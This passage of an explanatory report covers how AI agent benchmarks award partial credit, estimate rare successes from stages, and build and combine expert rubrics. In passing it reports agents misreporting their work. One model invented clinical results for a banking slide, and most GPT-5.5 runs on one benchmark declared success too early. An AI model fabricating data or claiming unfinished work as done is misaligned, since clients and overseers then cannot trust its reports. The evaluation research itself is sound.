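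A milestone can also be a state that every successful run must pass through. For example, measuring a model's accuracy properly requires forecasts for days the model has not seen, so the verifier can look for these forecasts, whatever software the agent used. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses such milestones for hacking exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden string. The checkpoints, taken from published solutions, include identifying a service that runs on the computer, recovering login details and obtaining a shell, which lets the agent run commands there. The agent may use any tool. These checkpoints are fair because each exercise has a single solution path. If there were a second, an agent that found it could solve the exercise and still miss several checkpoints.

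Finally, a milestone can be a step in a prescribed procedure. The verifier might require the agent to download the readings from each sensor's web page, clean them, and only then fit the model. But an agent could get all the readings with one request to the city's database instead of opening the web pages. Another could fit a rough model first, use its largest errors to find the broken sensors, then clean the data and fit the model again. Either agent could lose points even if its report was as good as the designer's.

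Sometimes, though, the procedure is part of what the client needs. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company in which agents carry out 175 tasks, using the company's websites and chatting with coworkers played by a language model. In one task, the agent fills in a section of a US tax form. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for asking the finance director about two ambiguous ones. An agent that guesses those two answers correctly produces the same form, but a company would have good reason to prefer the agent that asked.

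### Partial credit in TheAgentCompany

Each checkpoint in TheAgentCompany is worth points based on its importance to the task. Most evaluators are short Python functions that check files, the company's websites or the chat messages. Some also check the record of the agent's actions, such as its browsing history.

Xu and colleagues calculate two scores from the checkpoints. The full completion score, $S_{\text{full}}$, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is

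$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

Half of the credit therefore depends on finishing everything.

One project-management task has five points. The agent has to open the analytics page of Plane, a planning tool (one point), collect six figures about the company's open and unassigned work (three points), and post a summary in a chat channel (one point). Suppose an agent gets the right figures through Plane's programming interface and posts the summary, but never opens the analytics page. It has four of the five points, so its score is

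$$0.5 \times \frac{4}{5} + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$$

With the fifth point, the score would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The last point is worth 0.6, and each of the others is worth 0.1.

The task tells the agent to go to the analytics page, so the verifier is right to withhold the point. But the colleagues who read the summary get the same figures either way. Another agent that opens the page and collects the figures but forgets to post them also earns four points and scores 0.4, although its colleagues receive nothing.

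A single checkpoint can also give partial credit. In the researchers' example, an agent copies a code repository but fails to run the test-coverage script in it, so it earns one of the checkpoint's two points. It finishes the task with four of eight points in total and a score of 0.25.

To correct false rejections, Xu and colleagues' scoring framework grants full credit to a sound deliverable that got none because an evaluator misjudged an intermediate step. This can only work in tasks where something other than the steps shows that the deliverable is sound. In those tasks, the steps are useful mainly for describing how unsuccessful runs failed.

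The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a mean partial score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task, and about 26% on the tasks it did not complete. The model dates from 2025, so these numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

### OSWorld 2.0 and long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies many more checkpoints to much longer tasks. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks on a desktop computer with ordinary applications and 31 simulated websites, such as email, banking and team chat. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The original scored each task as pass or fail, which the researchers considered too coarse for tasks this long. The new version averages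 27.25 checkpoints per task. An agent's partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints it meets, and it completes a task only if this score is 1.00.

The verifier applies every checkpoint to the final state of the computer, in no fixed order. Each checkpoint tests part of the finished work, so the agent is free to choose how to complete it. Checking only at the end also avoids rewarding work that has gone out of date. In one task, the agent prepares purchase orders while its manager sends new messages that raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An earlier check could have given credit for a form that was correct before the messages arrived but wrong by the end.

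The disadvantage is that an agent gets no credit for work that leaves no trace at the end. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can estimate and control their own runtime on tasks from many benchmarks. In 56 of its runs, the agent saved nothing that a verifier could grade, or its work disappeared when the run ended. All 56 scored zero, however far the agent had got.

The best configuration at publication, Claude Opus 4.8 with its highest reasoning setting and several actions per turn, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a mean partial score of 54.8%. It therefore met about 43% of the weighted checkpoints on the tasks it did not complete. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later, so the best completion rate is probably higher now.

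Yuan and colleagues also broke down the completion rates of four models by how long a person would need. These are the results for the two stronger models:

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
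| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other two models also completed none of the longest tasks. There were only seventeen of these, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all seventeen about one time in six. Still, the decline across the whole table is hard to explain by chance.

Some decline follows from the scoring rule. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would complete a task with 27 checkpoints 25% of the time and a task with 54 checkpoints 6% of the time. Its average partial score would be 95% on both. But real checkpoints are far from independent. An agent with a 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 independent checkpoints would practically never complete a task, yet Claude Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the tasks, so it evidently did very well on some and badly on others.

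Yuan and colleagues conclude that completion falls toward zero on the longest workflows while partial scores stay high. The evidence that partial scores stay high is weaker. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% had a partial score below 0.3 when averaged across five models. Two of those models score only about 22% on the whole benchmark and pull the average down, so the stronger ones may have done considerably better. Still, the gap between partial and complete success is better established for the whole benchmark than for its longest tasks.

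### Comparing partial scores

Later results on these benchmarks are hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. *AgentTime* keeps the strict rule for both OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, and counts a task as complete only if it scores 1. *AgencyBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, counts a task as passed if it earns at least 60% of the score, so an agent can have a high pass rate even if every deliverable has something wrong with it.

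Partial scores also depend on how finely the designer divides the work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents gather information and organize it into documents, splits each checkpoint into several evaluation steps. It reports complete success alongside several partial measures. A strict one is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct. A looser one is the share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged across checkpoints. Suppose a task has three checkpoints of four steps each, and an agent gets four, three and three steps right. Its complete success score is 0, its strict partial score is 0.33, and its looser partial score is 0.83.

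Benchmarks also differ in how they score serious mistakes. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, sets the whole score to zero when the agent fails a mandatory requirement, which pulls down the average for incomplete work. In one setting, a Gemini model attempted 25 tasks eight times each, fully passing 77 of the 200 attempts (38.5%) with a mean score of 0.513 across all of them. The other attempts therefore averaged about 0.21, roughly half of what Claude Opus 4.8 earned on its incomplete tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Because of the zero-score rule, this gap does not show that the Gemini model got less done.

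Agents' Last Exam describes its checks as either deliverable-based or milestone-based. Because scoring begins only after the agent has stopped, a milestone can count only if it leaves evidence, as the box choices in the chest X-ray task do. A score of 0.5 may mean that half the values in a table were correct on one task, and that the agent finished the first part of the work but not the second on another.

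### Estimating rare successes from stages

Milestones can also help estimate low success rates. If an agent succeeds at a task once in several hundred attempts, evaluators may run the task a hundred times and never see a success. They then know the success rate is low, but not whether it is one in 200 or one in a million. The difference matters for dangerous capabilities, where even rare success could do harm.

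Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way around this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each stage, they start the agent from a state in which the earlier stages are already complete and measure how often it passes. If $M_i$ means that the agent passes stage $i$, the estimate for a task with four stages is

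$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\, P(M_2 \mid M_1)\, P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)\, P(M_4 \mid M_1, M_2, M_3)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose evaluators try each stage of a hacking exercise 100 times, with these invented results:

| Stage | Passes in 100 trials | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vulnerable service | 80 | 0.80 |
| Recover login details, given the service | 50 | 0.50 |
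| Obtain a shell, given the login details | 20 | 0.20 |
| Gain administrator rights, given a shell | 5 | 0.05 |

The product is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.004, or one success in 250 runs. If this is the true rate, 100 complete runs would produce no successes about two-thirds of the time.

The gain in precision can be large. If an agent passes each of a task's two stages 5% of the time, the estimate from 100 trials per stage has less than a ninth of the variance of the estimate from 100 complete runs. Both methods use a similar amount of computing, because each stage trial covers only part of the task. Only about five of the 100 complete runs would reach the second stage, so the evaluators would learn very little about it.

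The multiplication is exact if every successful run passes through all four stages. But suppose that in another 1% of runs the agent finds a flaw that gives it administrator rights without any login details. The true success rate is then 1.4%, more than three times the estimate of 0.4%.

Other researchers later found this bias when they tried the method on ten small programming, logic and mathematics tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the estimates were mostly close to the observed rates. When they instead counted every run with a correct final answer, the observed rate was above the estimate's upper bound on seven of the ten tasks. Such underestimates are more serious than overestimates when the capability is dangerous. On one calculation about quantities of freon, a refrigerant, the success rate estimated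 from the stages was 56%, but the model gave the correct final answer in 91% of runs, evidently because it could do so without getting every intermediate value right.

The estimate also depends on the state each stage starts from. Evaluators can start a later stage from an expert's solution to the earlier ones, or from one of the agent's own successful attempts. An expert's half-finished program may be cleaner than anything the agent would write, which makes the next stage unrealistically easy. It may also be organized in a way the agent handles badly, which makes the next stage harder.

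The rarest success among the ten tasks shows how large this effect can be. The model had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again according to the output. It passed the first stage in only seven of 100 trials, and even those seven programs were poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second stage started from those programs and 4.3% when it started from a human-written one. In 100 complete runs, the model passed both stages once. The true rate is uncertain with only one success, but the two estimates are so far apart that at least one must be far off.

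The method should work best on the hacking exercises and other tasks that have only one plausible route. Even for these tasks, the evaluators need realistic starting states. Open-ended work, such as building a website, has too many possible routes for one list of stages to cover.

### What partial progress is worth

Partial scores are most informative where almost no run succeeds. None of the four models completed any of OSWorld 2.0's longest tasks, so the completion rate can't show which came closest, or whether the next version of a model has improved. Milestones also help developers diagnose failures. If an agent collects the right figures but never posts them, its developers should look at how it handles the chat program rather than data.

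A run's score may differ considerably from the value of the work to the person who needs it. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent spent 493 steps preparing a claim for conference travel. It read the reimbursement policy, matched receipts with bank charges, found an employee number in an old claim, and submitted five expense lines with three attachments. The run lost points because some details of the daily allowance were wrong and the attachments lacked a few images. It scored 0.76, but a finance office would probably send the claim back.

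The 0.76 result is more useful to the employee if they know what is wrong with it. Correcting two known mistakes takes minutes, but finding them may mean going through all the receipts again. Agents often give no warning. Yuan and colleagues labelled 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs as having stopped or declared success too early, with important work missing or the result not properly checked.

A high partial score can also hide one serious error among many correct items. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), which scores agents' recorded actions against a checklist, therefore reports a second measure that is 1 only if the agent violated no item. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent can successfully upload a code repository but leak a secret access key with it. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from the task score.

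The choice of measure affects which agent looks like better value. GPT-5.5's partial score was only about five points below that of Claude Opus 4.8, at roughly a third of the cost per task ($25.50 against $72.40), but Claude Opus 4.8 completed over 50% more tasks. A customer who can use unfinished work might reasonably choose GPT-5.5, while one who needs as many finished tasks as possible would have reason to pay more for Claude Opus 4.8.

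Neither measure suits every purpose, but a designer can bring them closer together by asking whether the client could use the work if the agent stopped at a given milestone. The cleaned table of air-quality readings passes this test, because the department can use it without the report. The first two milestones of one task in TheAgentCompany fail it. The task asks for a running database server and awards one point for copying the source code, three for building the program and two for the working server. An agent that stops after the build gets four of the six points and a partial score of 0.33, but the person who asked for a server has nothing to connect to. A designer who wants the mean score to reflect useful work could record the first two milestones for diagnosis and give points only for the server.

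## Rubrics: writing professional judgement as criteria

A script can test whether a database server runs, but deciding whether a valuation is good enough to send to a client takes professional judgement. A rubric splits this judgement into criteria, but experts still have to choose them, which is most of the difficulty.

### What makes a criterion gradable

A criterion is gradable if two competent people would reach the same verdict on the same deliverable. "The valuation is sound" fails this test because one banker may object to the growth rate, while another accepts it but dislikes the companies chosen for comparison.

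In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked that each criterion was unambiguous, self-contained, atomic and unique. A self-contained criterion makes sense without the rest of the rubric, and an atomic one tests a single thing. "The discount rate and the growth rate are correct" is not atomic, so two graders may disagree about how to score a workbook in which only one rate is right.

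Suppose the task is to value a company by the discounted cash flow method, which forecasts the cash a company will produce and counts later amounts for less. An author could replace "the valuation is sound" with these invented criteria:

| Criterion | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|
| The workbook forecasts cash flow separately for each year from 2027 to 2031 | A property that the criterion describes |
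| The discount rate is between 8.9% and 9.1% | An expected value in the criterion |
| The value per share is between $41 and $43 | An expected value in the criterion |
| Raising the discount rate lowers the value per share | A property that the criterion describes |
| The long-term growth rate is plausible for a mature company | The grader's professional knowledge |
| The comparison companies are similar in business and size | The grader's professional knowledge |

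The author could change the fifth criterion to "The long-term growth rate is at most 3%". Any grader could then apply it, but an analyst who made a good case for 3.2% would fail. Adding an expected value makes verdicts more consistent, but it also writes the author's opinion into the rubric.

Most criteria in real rubrics seem to need little outside knowledge. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,464 banking criteria by the main check each one requires. The grader recalculates a figure from its inputs for 21.2% of them, and compares a stated value with the request or the source data for 16.2%. Another 16.5% concern fonts, colours and layout. About a tenth concern accounting conventions, or disclosures and strategic claims, and these are the most likely to need a professional.

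Two bankers working separately gave the same verdict on 92.1% of these criteria. Bankers agreed much less when Lau and colleagues asked them to rate whole deliverables. When one banker chose one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because it is easier to agree on a yes-or-no question than on a scale, but the gap is large enough to suggest that splitting the judgement into separate criteria helps.

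### How bankers wrote the rubrics for BankerToolBench

BankerToolBench consists of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do at work, such as modelling a merger or preparing slides for a client. Each task took bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours. An agent typically has to hand in several files that are consistent with one another.

The team began by asking committees of bankers to criticise deliverables freely, without a list of criteria. Different bankers found very different flaws in the same files. From these comments, the bankers settled on six categories:

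- technical correctness
- readiness for the client
- following instructions
- transparency about sources and assumptions
- consistency across files
- risk and compliance

Every rubric has several criteria in each category.

To create a task, a banker writes a request based on a past job and produces an expected deliverable. The banker then compares that deliverable with an AI agent's attempt and writes the rubric. A second banker reviews everything and sends it back until both are satisfied, and two further reviewers must accept the result.

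At first, committees struggled to agree, and rubrics for similar tasks were inconsistent. The team therefore gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, targets for how much each category should count, and templates for common types of task. In the template for a leveraged buyout (buying a company largely with borrowed money), the banker only had to fill in key values such as the debt.

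Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $p_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

$$\text{Score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The rubrics in the April 2026 paper average 150 criteria. They have since become shorter. In a random sample of 24 tasks from version 1.1, the longest rubric has 128 criteria.

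With so many criteria, even a critical one has little effect on the score. If 150 criteria have an average weight of 4, their weights add up to 600, and failing one critical criterion lowers the score by only 1.7 points out of 100. A deliverable could score 98 with an error that would make it unacceptable to a client.

GPT-5.4 had the highest mean score of the nine models, at 58.1, but its deliverables passed every critical criterion in only 2% of tasks. Bankers also rated deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without the rubrics, and considered none ready to send unchanged. These models date from early 2026, so current ones probably do better.

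Scores by category show differences that are not visible in the total. Claude Opus 4.6 met 63% of the criteria on client readiness, more than any other model, but most of the key values in its financial models were typed numbers rather than formulas. One merger model by GPT-5.4 scored 22, and all of its results were typed numbers.

### Few criteria, all of them required

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built 33 simulated workplaces, each around a client project in investment banking, management consulting or corporate law. Professionals acted as the project team for five to ten days, and their emails, research and finished work became the files that agents have to search. Each workplace has 166 files on average. The benchmark has 480 tasks, 160 for each profession.

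Each task has between one and ten criteria, with an average of 4.06. The criteria cover only what a complete answer needs, so an agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. The criteria are unweighted, and agents get no credit for polish.

Such a small number of criteria can be enough because 422 of the tasks ask only for a message. In one task, the agent must report a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. A grader can use that one number to check whether the agent found the right files and combined them correctly, although an agent could occasionally get it right by luck.

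Bankers who worked with Lau and colleagues objected that the rubrics in earlier benchmarks, including this one, were incomplete and could reward unusable work. Their concern is reasonable for the 58 tasks that require a file. The rubrics for the other tasks may well be complete, and the more serious limitation is that those tasks cover only a small part of a banker's job.

In the original results of January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing 24.0% of tasks on an average attempt. It met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, later measured a pass rate of 38.9% for Qwen3.8-Max. They used 452 of the tasks with a different harness and grading model, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

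### Rubrics in the shape of a tree

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, arranges its criteria in a tree. The whole reproduction is at the top, and each branch divides into more specific requirements. A grader judges only the criteria at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and gives each one a 1 or a 0. The score of every point above is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

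$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of a child $c$ and $w_c$ is its weight. This small invented tree has three branches:

| Branch and weight | Leaf criterion and weight | Verdict | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The code implements the paper's loss function (3) | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| | The code uses the paper's learning rate (1) | 0 | |
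| Main experiment (3) | The training program runs to the end (1) | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| | The accuracy is within one point of the paper's (1) | 0 | |
| Test without the new component (1) | The results include this test (1) | 0 | 0 |

The total score is (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.50.

The tree prevents a topic from gaining weight just because the author described it in more detail. Suppose the author splits the criterion for the loss function into three, each with a weight of 1, and the agent meets them all. The method branch still scores 0.75 and the total stays at 0.50. In a flat list with equal weights, the same split would raise the score for the same work from 2/5 = 0.40 to 4/7 = 0.57.

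However, a leaf's importance is harder to see in a tree. The learning rate has a weight of 1 out of 4 in a branch with a weight of 2 out of 6, so it counts for 1/12 of the total. The last leaf also has a weight of 1 but counts for 1/6, because nothing else shares its branch. An author should check each leaf's share of the total as well as its individual weight.

### Tying criteria to observable events

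A rubric can use graded scales instead of pass-or-fail criteria. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) grades from 1 to 5 and requires the boundaries between scores to refer to events that a grader can observe in the agent's record or files.

They test agents in two environments. In one, the agent turns designs made in Figma, a design program, into working web pages (33 tasks). In the other, it uses a set of source documents to write programs that produce teaching videos, animations and slides (183 chapters from 41 courses). For each environment, experts write a workflow guide that serves as both the agent's instructions and the standard for the rubrics.

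One of the four rubrics for how agents carry out the Figma work concerns design tokens, which are named settings for things like colours and fonts. To score 3, the agent must put at least four of six types of setting into a shared file and use them in the code. To score 4, it must also, among other things, create this file before writing the page's components. A grader can check that order in the record, whereas a criterion such as "the agent planned well" would leave each grader to decide what good planning is.

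Gupta and Chandwani had three language models grade the same 92 runs with two sets of rubrics, one written by a model and the other by experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.46 with the model's rubrics and 0.60 with the experts' rubrics.

They credit the improvement to both the experts' knowledge of the work and the observable boundaries, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. The model wrote eight rubrics with general labels ranging from "Inadequate" to "Expert", while the experts wrote four with observable boundaries. A model told to write observable boundaries might have done as well. The improvement also came almost entirely from pairs that included Gemini. Agreement between Claude and GPT was 0.63 with the model's rubrics and 0.64 with the experts'.

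Agreement between graders also doesn't show that they measure what an expert cares about. On individual runs, the kappa between the models' process scores and a human expert's ratings was only 0.06. This low figure is less worrying because the expert rated the finished pages, while the process rubrics cover how the agent worked. But agreement was hardly better (0.08) when a model scored the pages themselves.

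The general rubrics for the teaching materials follow the rule only loosely. For visual design, a score of 4 requires a "professional appearance" and a 5 requires "exceptional production quality", so the grader has to decide what separates the two.

### Rubrics that models write and repair

Expert rubrics take a lot of time to write. The 172 bankers who created BankerToolBench's tasks worked more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours for each task in the final benchmark. Zhu and colleagues instead use a language model, GLM-5.2, to create 20,000 tasks and their rubrics in 65 occupations. For each task, the model finds real documents on the web, invents others to complete the situation, and writes a request and a rubric with 42 criteria on average.

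An agent then attempts the task, and the model grades the result. For every criterion that does not receive full credit, it looks for the cause. Suppose a task asks for a safety review of a machine:

- If the files describe an exposed chain and the review leaves it out, the agent is at fault.
- If the rubric requires a clearance of 2 inches but the files give a minimum of 1 inch, the rubric is at fault.
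- If the request refers to a test log that nobody attached, the task is at fault.

A failure on a criterion can have more than one cause. The model repairs faults in the rubric or the task but doesn't correct the agent's own mistakes, and then the agent tries again. If the same criterion still has a rubric or task fault after three rounds, the system discards the task and builds a new one.

At first, GLM-5.2 attributed an average of 1.66 failed criteria per task to flaws in the rubric and 0.92 to flaws in the task, together at most 6% of all criteria. Both numbers were zero after three rounds, but the system accepts a task only when they are zero, so this result shows that the procedure finishes without establishing that the rubrics are sound. GLM-5.2 also performs every step, so it may overlook the same mistake when writing and checking a criterion. It investigates only criteria that the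 agent failed, so a criterion that is too easy can go unnoticed.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on recordings of GLM-5.2 doing these tasks. Its pass rate on APEX-Agents rose from 13.4% to 25.2%, which suggests the tasks are useful for training. But they did not train a comparison model on unrepaired tasks, so the benefit of repairing the rubrics is unknown.

### One error, several lost points

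A rubric can penalise the same error several times even if no two criteria say the same thing. In one WorkGenesis task, an engineer reviews three designs for a guard on a metal-forming machine. For a guard with a hinge, the safe distance in inches depends on how many seconds the machine takes to stop:

$$\text{distance} = 63 \times (\text{longest stopping time} + 0.10) + 2.0$$

The longest time in the test data is 0.42 seconds, so the distance is 63 × 0.52 + 2.0 = 34.76 inches. The design leaves only 14.5 inches, about 20.3 too few.

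Separate criteria require the stopping time of 0.42 (2 points), the total time of 0.52 (1 point), the distance of 34.76 (4 points) and the shortfall of 20.3 (4 points). An agent that mistakenly uses an average stopping time of 0.38 seconds would get a distance of 32.24 inches and lose all 11 of these points, out of a total of 98, even if it correctly rejects the design.

Lau and colleagues use a language model to flag redundant criteria, and reviewers check that each one is unique. This removes repetitions but would not help here, because the four criteria test different numbers. A rubric writer could instead give credit for the distance if the agent applied the formula correctly to its own stopping time. The writer could also place the four criteria in one branch of a tree, which limits the total credit the agent can lose on them. Sometimes the larger penalty is fair, for instance when an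 early mistake makes the rest of the work useless.

### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric can also miss a serious fault that its author didn't anticipate. In one BankerToolBench task, GPT-5.4 had to compare several drugs and cite its sources. It found no filings for one of them, so it invented precise clinical results and put them on a slide. Those results would have met a criterion that only required results for every drug.

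Comparing the expected deliverable with an agent's attempt, as the bankers did, helps rubric writers anticipate such faults. Vidgen and colleagues' experts also collected answers from three leading models while writing their tasks. But both methods reveal the mistakes of particular models, and later models may make different ones.

Penalties can cover a whole class of faults without listing each case. The guard task deducts 3 points for invented citations or unsupported safety rules, and 5 points if the review claims official approval. These penalties may be too small. A review that earned all 98 points but falsely claimed approval would still score about 95%.

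Comparing rubric scores with experts' overall opinions can help reveal missing criteria. Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers how much editing the deliverables needed. Deliverables that scored at least 80 on the rubric were 3.35 times as likely as the rest to need only light edits or none. When one banker put a deliverable in this group, another banker was 3.68 times as likely to do the same. The rubric therefore predicts a banker's opinion almost as well as a second banker does. However, the researchers chose the 80 threshold because it gave the best result on these same ratings, so the rubric would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

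### Criteria that fit only the author's solution

The opposite problem is a criterion that describes how the author did the work rather than what the client needs. In LH-Bench, an agent that builds a web page scores 3 for verification if the code compiles. To score 4, it must also open a preview and fix at least one thing it sees there. An agent that builds the page perfectly the first time has nothing to fix, so it cannot score 4.

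Criteria with expected values can cause the same problem. One rubric in BankerToolBench requires a merger model to show cost savings of $30 million before tax. The verifier failed a merger model built by GPT-5.4 because it showed the savings after tax. A merger model that deducts tax at an earlier step can still arrive at the right profit, but Lau and colleagues present GPT-5.4's approach as a lack of expertise.

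Authors can reduce this problem by writing criteria that allow for alternatives. Another BankerToolBench criterion accepts either Excel's data table function or an equivalent set of formulas, and one on earnings per share allows a difference of five cents. This works only for alternatives that the author thinks of, so it also helps to have someone else do the task. Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks to complete 96 of them from scratch. They found minor problems with the request, the rubric or the accompanying information in 10% of these tasks, then looked for similar problems in the others.

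The request can also state the conventions that the rubric tests. BankerToolBench's requests already give more detail than a junior banker would normally receive. When Lau and colleagues added more professional knowledge and guidance on formatting, the models' scores rose significantly, so the agents had probably failed some of the earlier tests because they did not know the conventions.

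## Combining separate checks into one score

A deliverable may pass eight checks and fail two, but a leaderboard ranks it by a single score. The rule for combining the checks determines whether good work in one place can make up for a fault in another. It usually can under a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics, uses the term "compensation" for when an answer misses a critical criterion but recovers the lost credit by meeting easier ones.

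### Four patterns in Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues describe four ways of turning separate checks into a score:

| Pattern | Calculation | Can a strength make up for a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, then score | Zero if a required condition fails, otherwise a quality score | Not if the fault fails the gate |
| Weighted sum | Each measure times its weight, added together | Yes, in proportion to the weights |
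| Average of yes/no answers | The share of questions with the answer "yes" | Yes, and every question counts the same |
| Average over matched files | The mean score of the agent's files, each compared with its own reference | Yes, a good file offsets a bad one |

For the copied role-playing game, a vision model answers yes/no questions, such as whether the player's character appears and whether the map layout matches the original. If these questions have equal weights, a wrong map lowers the score by only as much as a missing character, although it probably spoils more of the game. Another question is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if the window doesn't show the orange circle that identifies RPGMaker XP. A picture of some other program therefore scores zero.

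An average score over files depends on how the program treats missing outputs. Suppose the reference folder holds ten photographs, and an agent edits only the three easiest, scoring 0.9 on each. The average is 0.9 if the program divides by the number of edited photographs it can match to a reference, but 0.27 if it divides by the number of references. Dividing by the number of matches would reward agents for skipping difficult files.

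Sun and colleagues report that gates followed by a score are the most common pattern. In their analysis, the great majority of scoring programs could return zero in at least two places before computing a graded score. That count probably overstates how many gates test the quality of the work, because some of these early exits handle a missing reference file or an empty output folder.

### The toolpath task

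The machining task combines a gate with a weighted sum. The score is zero if the agent's toolpath causes a collision or a gouge. Otherwise it depends on how far points on the simulated surface lie from the expert's surface:

$$\text{score} = 0.70\, s_{0.3} + 0.30\, s_{2.0}$$

where $s_{0.3}$ is the share of points within 0.3 mm and $s_{2.0}$ is the share within 2.0 mm. With shares of 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845. If the cutter collides, the same shares earn 0.

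Every point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm, so it counts in both terms and gets full credit. A point between 0.3 and 2.0 mm away gets 30% of the credit, and a point more than 2.0 mm away gets none. In the example, 80% of the points get full credit and 15% get 30% credit, which again gives 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.845.

A collision can break the cutter or damage the machine, however accurately the toolpath cuts the rest of the part. If collision avoidance were a criterion worth 20% of the total instead of a gate, the colliding toolpath would still score 0.80 × 0.845 = 0.676, although no workshop could safely run it.

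A gate only catches the fault it tests for. A toolpath that cuts nothing can't gouge the part, and the formula would count points as accurate wherever the finished surface coincides with the surface of the uncut block. Another check has to confirm that the agent machined the part at all.

### The transcription task

In the orchestral transcription task, the agent receives a recording and a brief that specifies the title, the tempo and 27 instruments. It must deliver a printable score as a PDF, a MIDI file (which stores notes as instructions for instruments rather than as sound) and a screenshot of the score in a notation program. The whole task scores zero if the PDF or the MIDI file is missing, or if the screenshot is missing or invalid. Once these gates are passed, the weights are:

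| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 30% |
| Rhythm | 30% |
| Dynamics (how loud or soft the notes are) | 20% |
| Assignment of instruments | 10% |
| Layout of the score | 10% |

With these weights, high marks on some checks can largely make up for failure on another. A transcription that assigns every part to the wrong instrument but is otherwise perfect would score 0.90. One that gets no marks for rhythm and full marks for everything else would score 0.70, although an orchestra could hardly play from it.

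Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found a matching project in Dorico, the notation program supplied with the task, and exported the MIDI file. Sun and colleagues report that the run had no confirmed PDF or screenshot, so it scored zero without any assessment of the music.

That zero is reasonable because the client asked for a score that musicians can read, and a MIDI file does not give them one. With the weights alone, the penalty for a missing PDF would also be too small. Layout is worth 10%, so an agent could skip the printed score and still get up to 0.90.

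The case against it is that the MIDI file may contain the hardest part of the work. Suppose its contents earned 0.9 for pitch, 0.8 for rhythm, 0.5 for dynamics, 1.0 for instruments and 0 for layout. The weighted sum would be 0.27 + 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.71. Someone could import this file into a notation program and prepare a printed score, which is much less work than transcribing 27 instruments by ear. Yet an agent that never opened the recording gets the same zero, so a developer can't tell from the zeros which agent needs help with music and which needs help with exporting files.

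This objection is weaker for the actual run. The agent seems to have exported the MIDI file from an existing project, so even a high mark for pitch would have been poor evidence that it could transcribe music. The zero is fair for the package as a whole, since the PDF was an explicit requirement. A zero for a missing screenshot alone would be harder to defend, because the screenshot is presumably meant mainly to show that the agent used the notation program, and the musicians don't need it.

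A benchmark can preserve this information by keeping the gate's result separate from the quality score. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional projects with several stages, gives its "fatal gates" a weight of zero and checks them apart from its weighted criteria. A benchmark designed this way could have reported the transcription run as "incomplete package" and still given its MIDI file the marks it deserved.

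### Caps and other alternatives to zero

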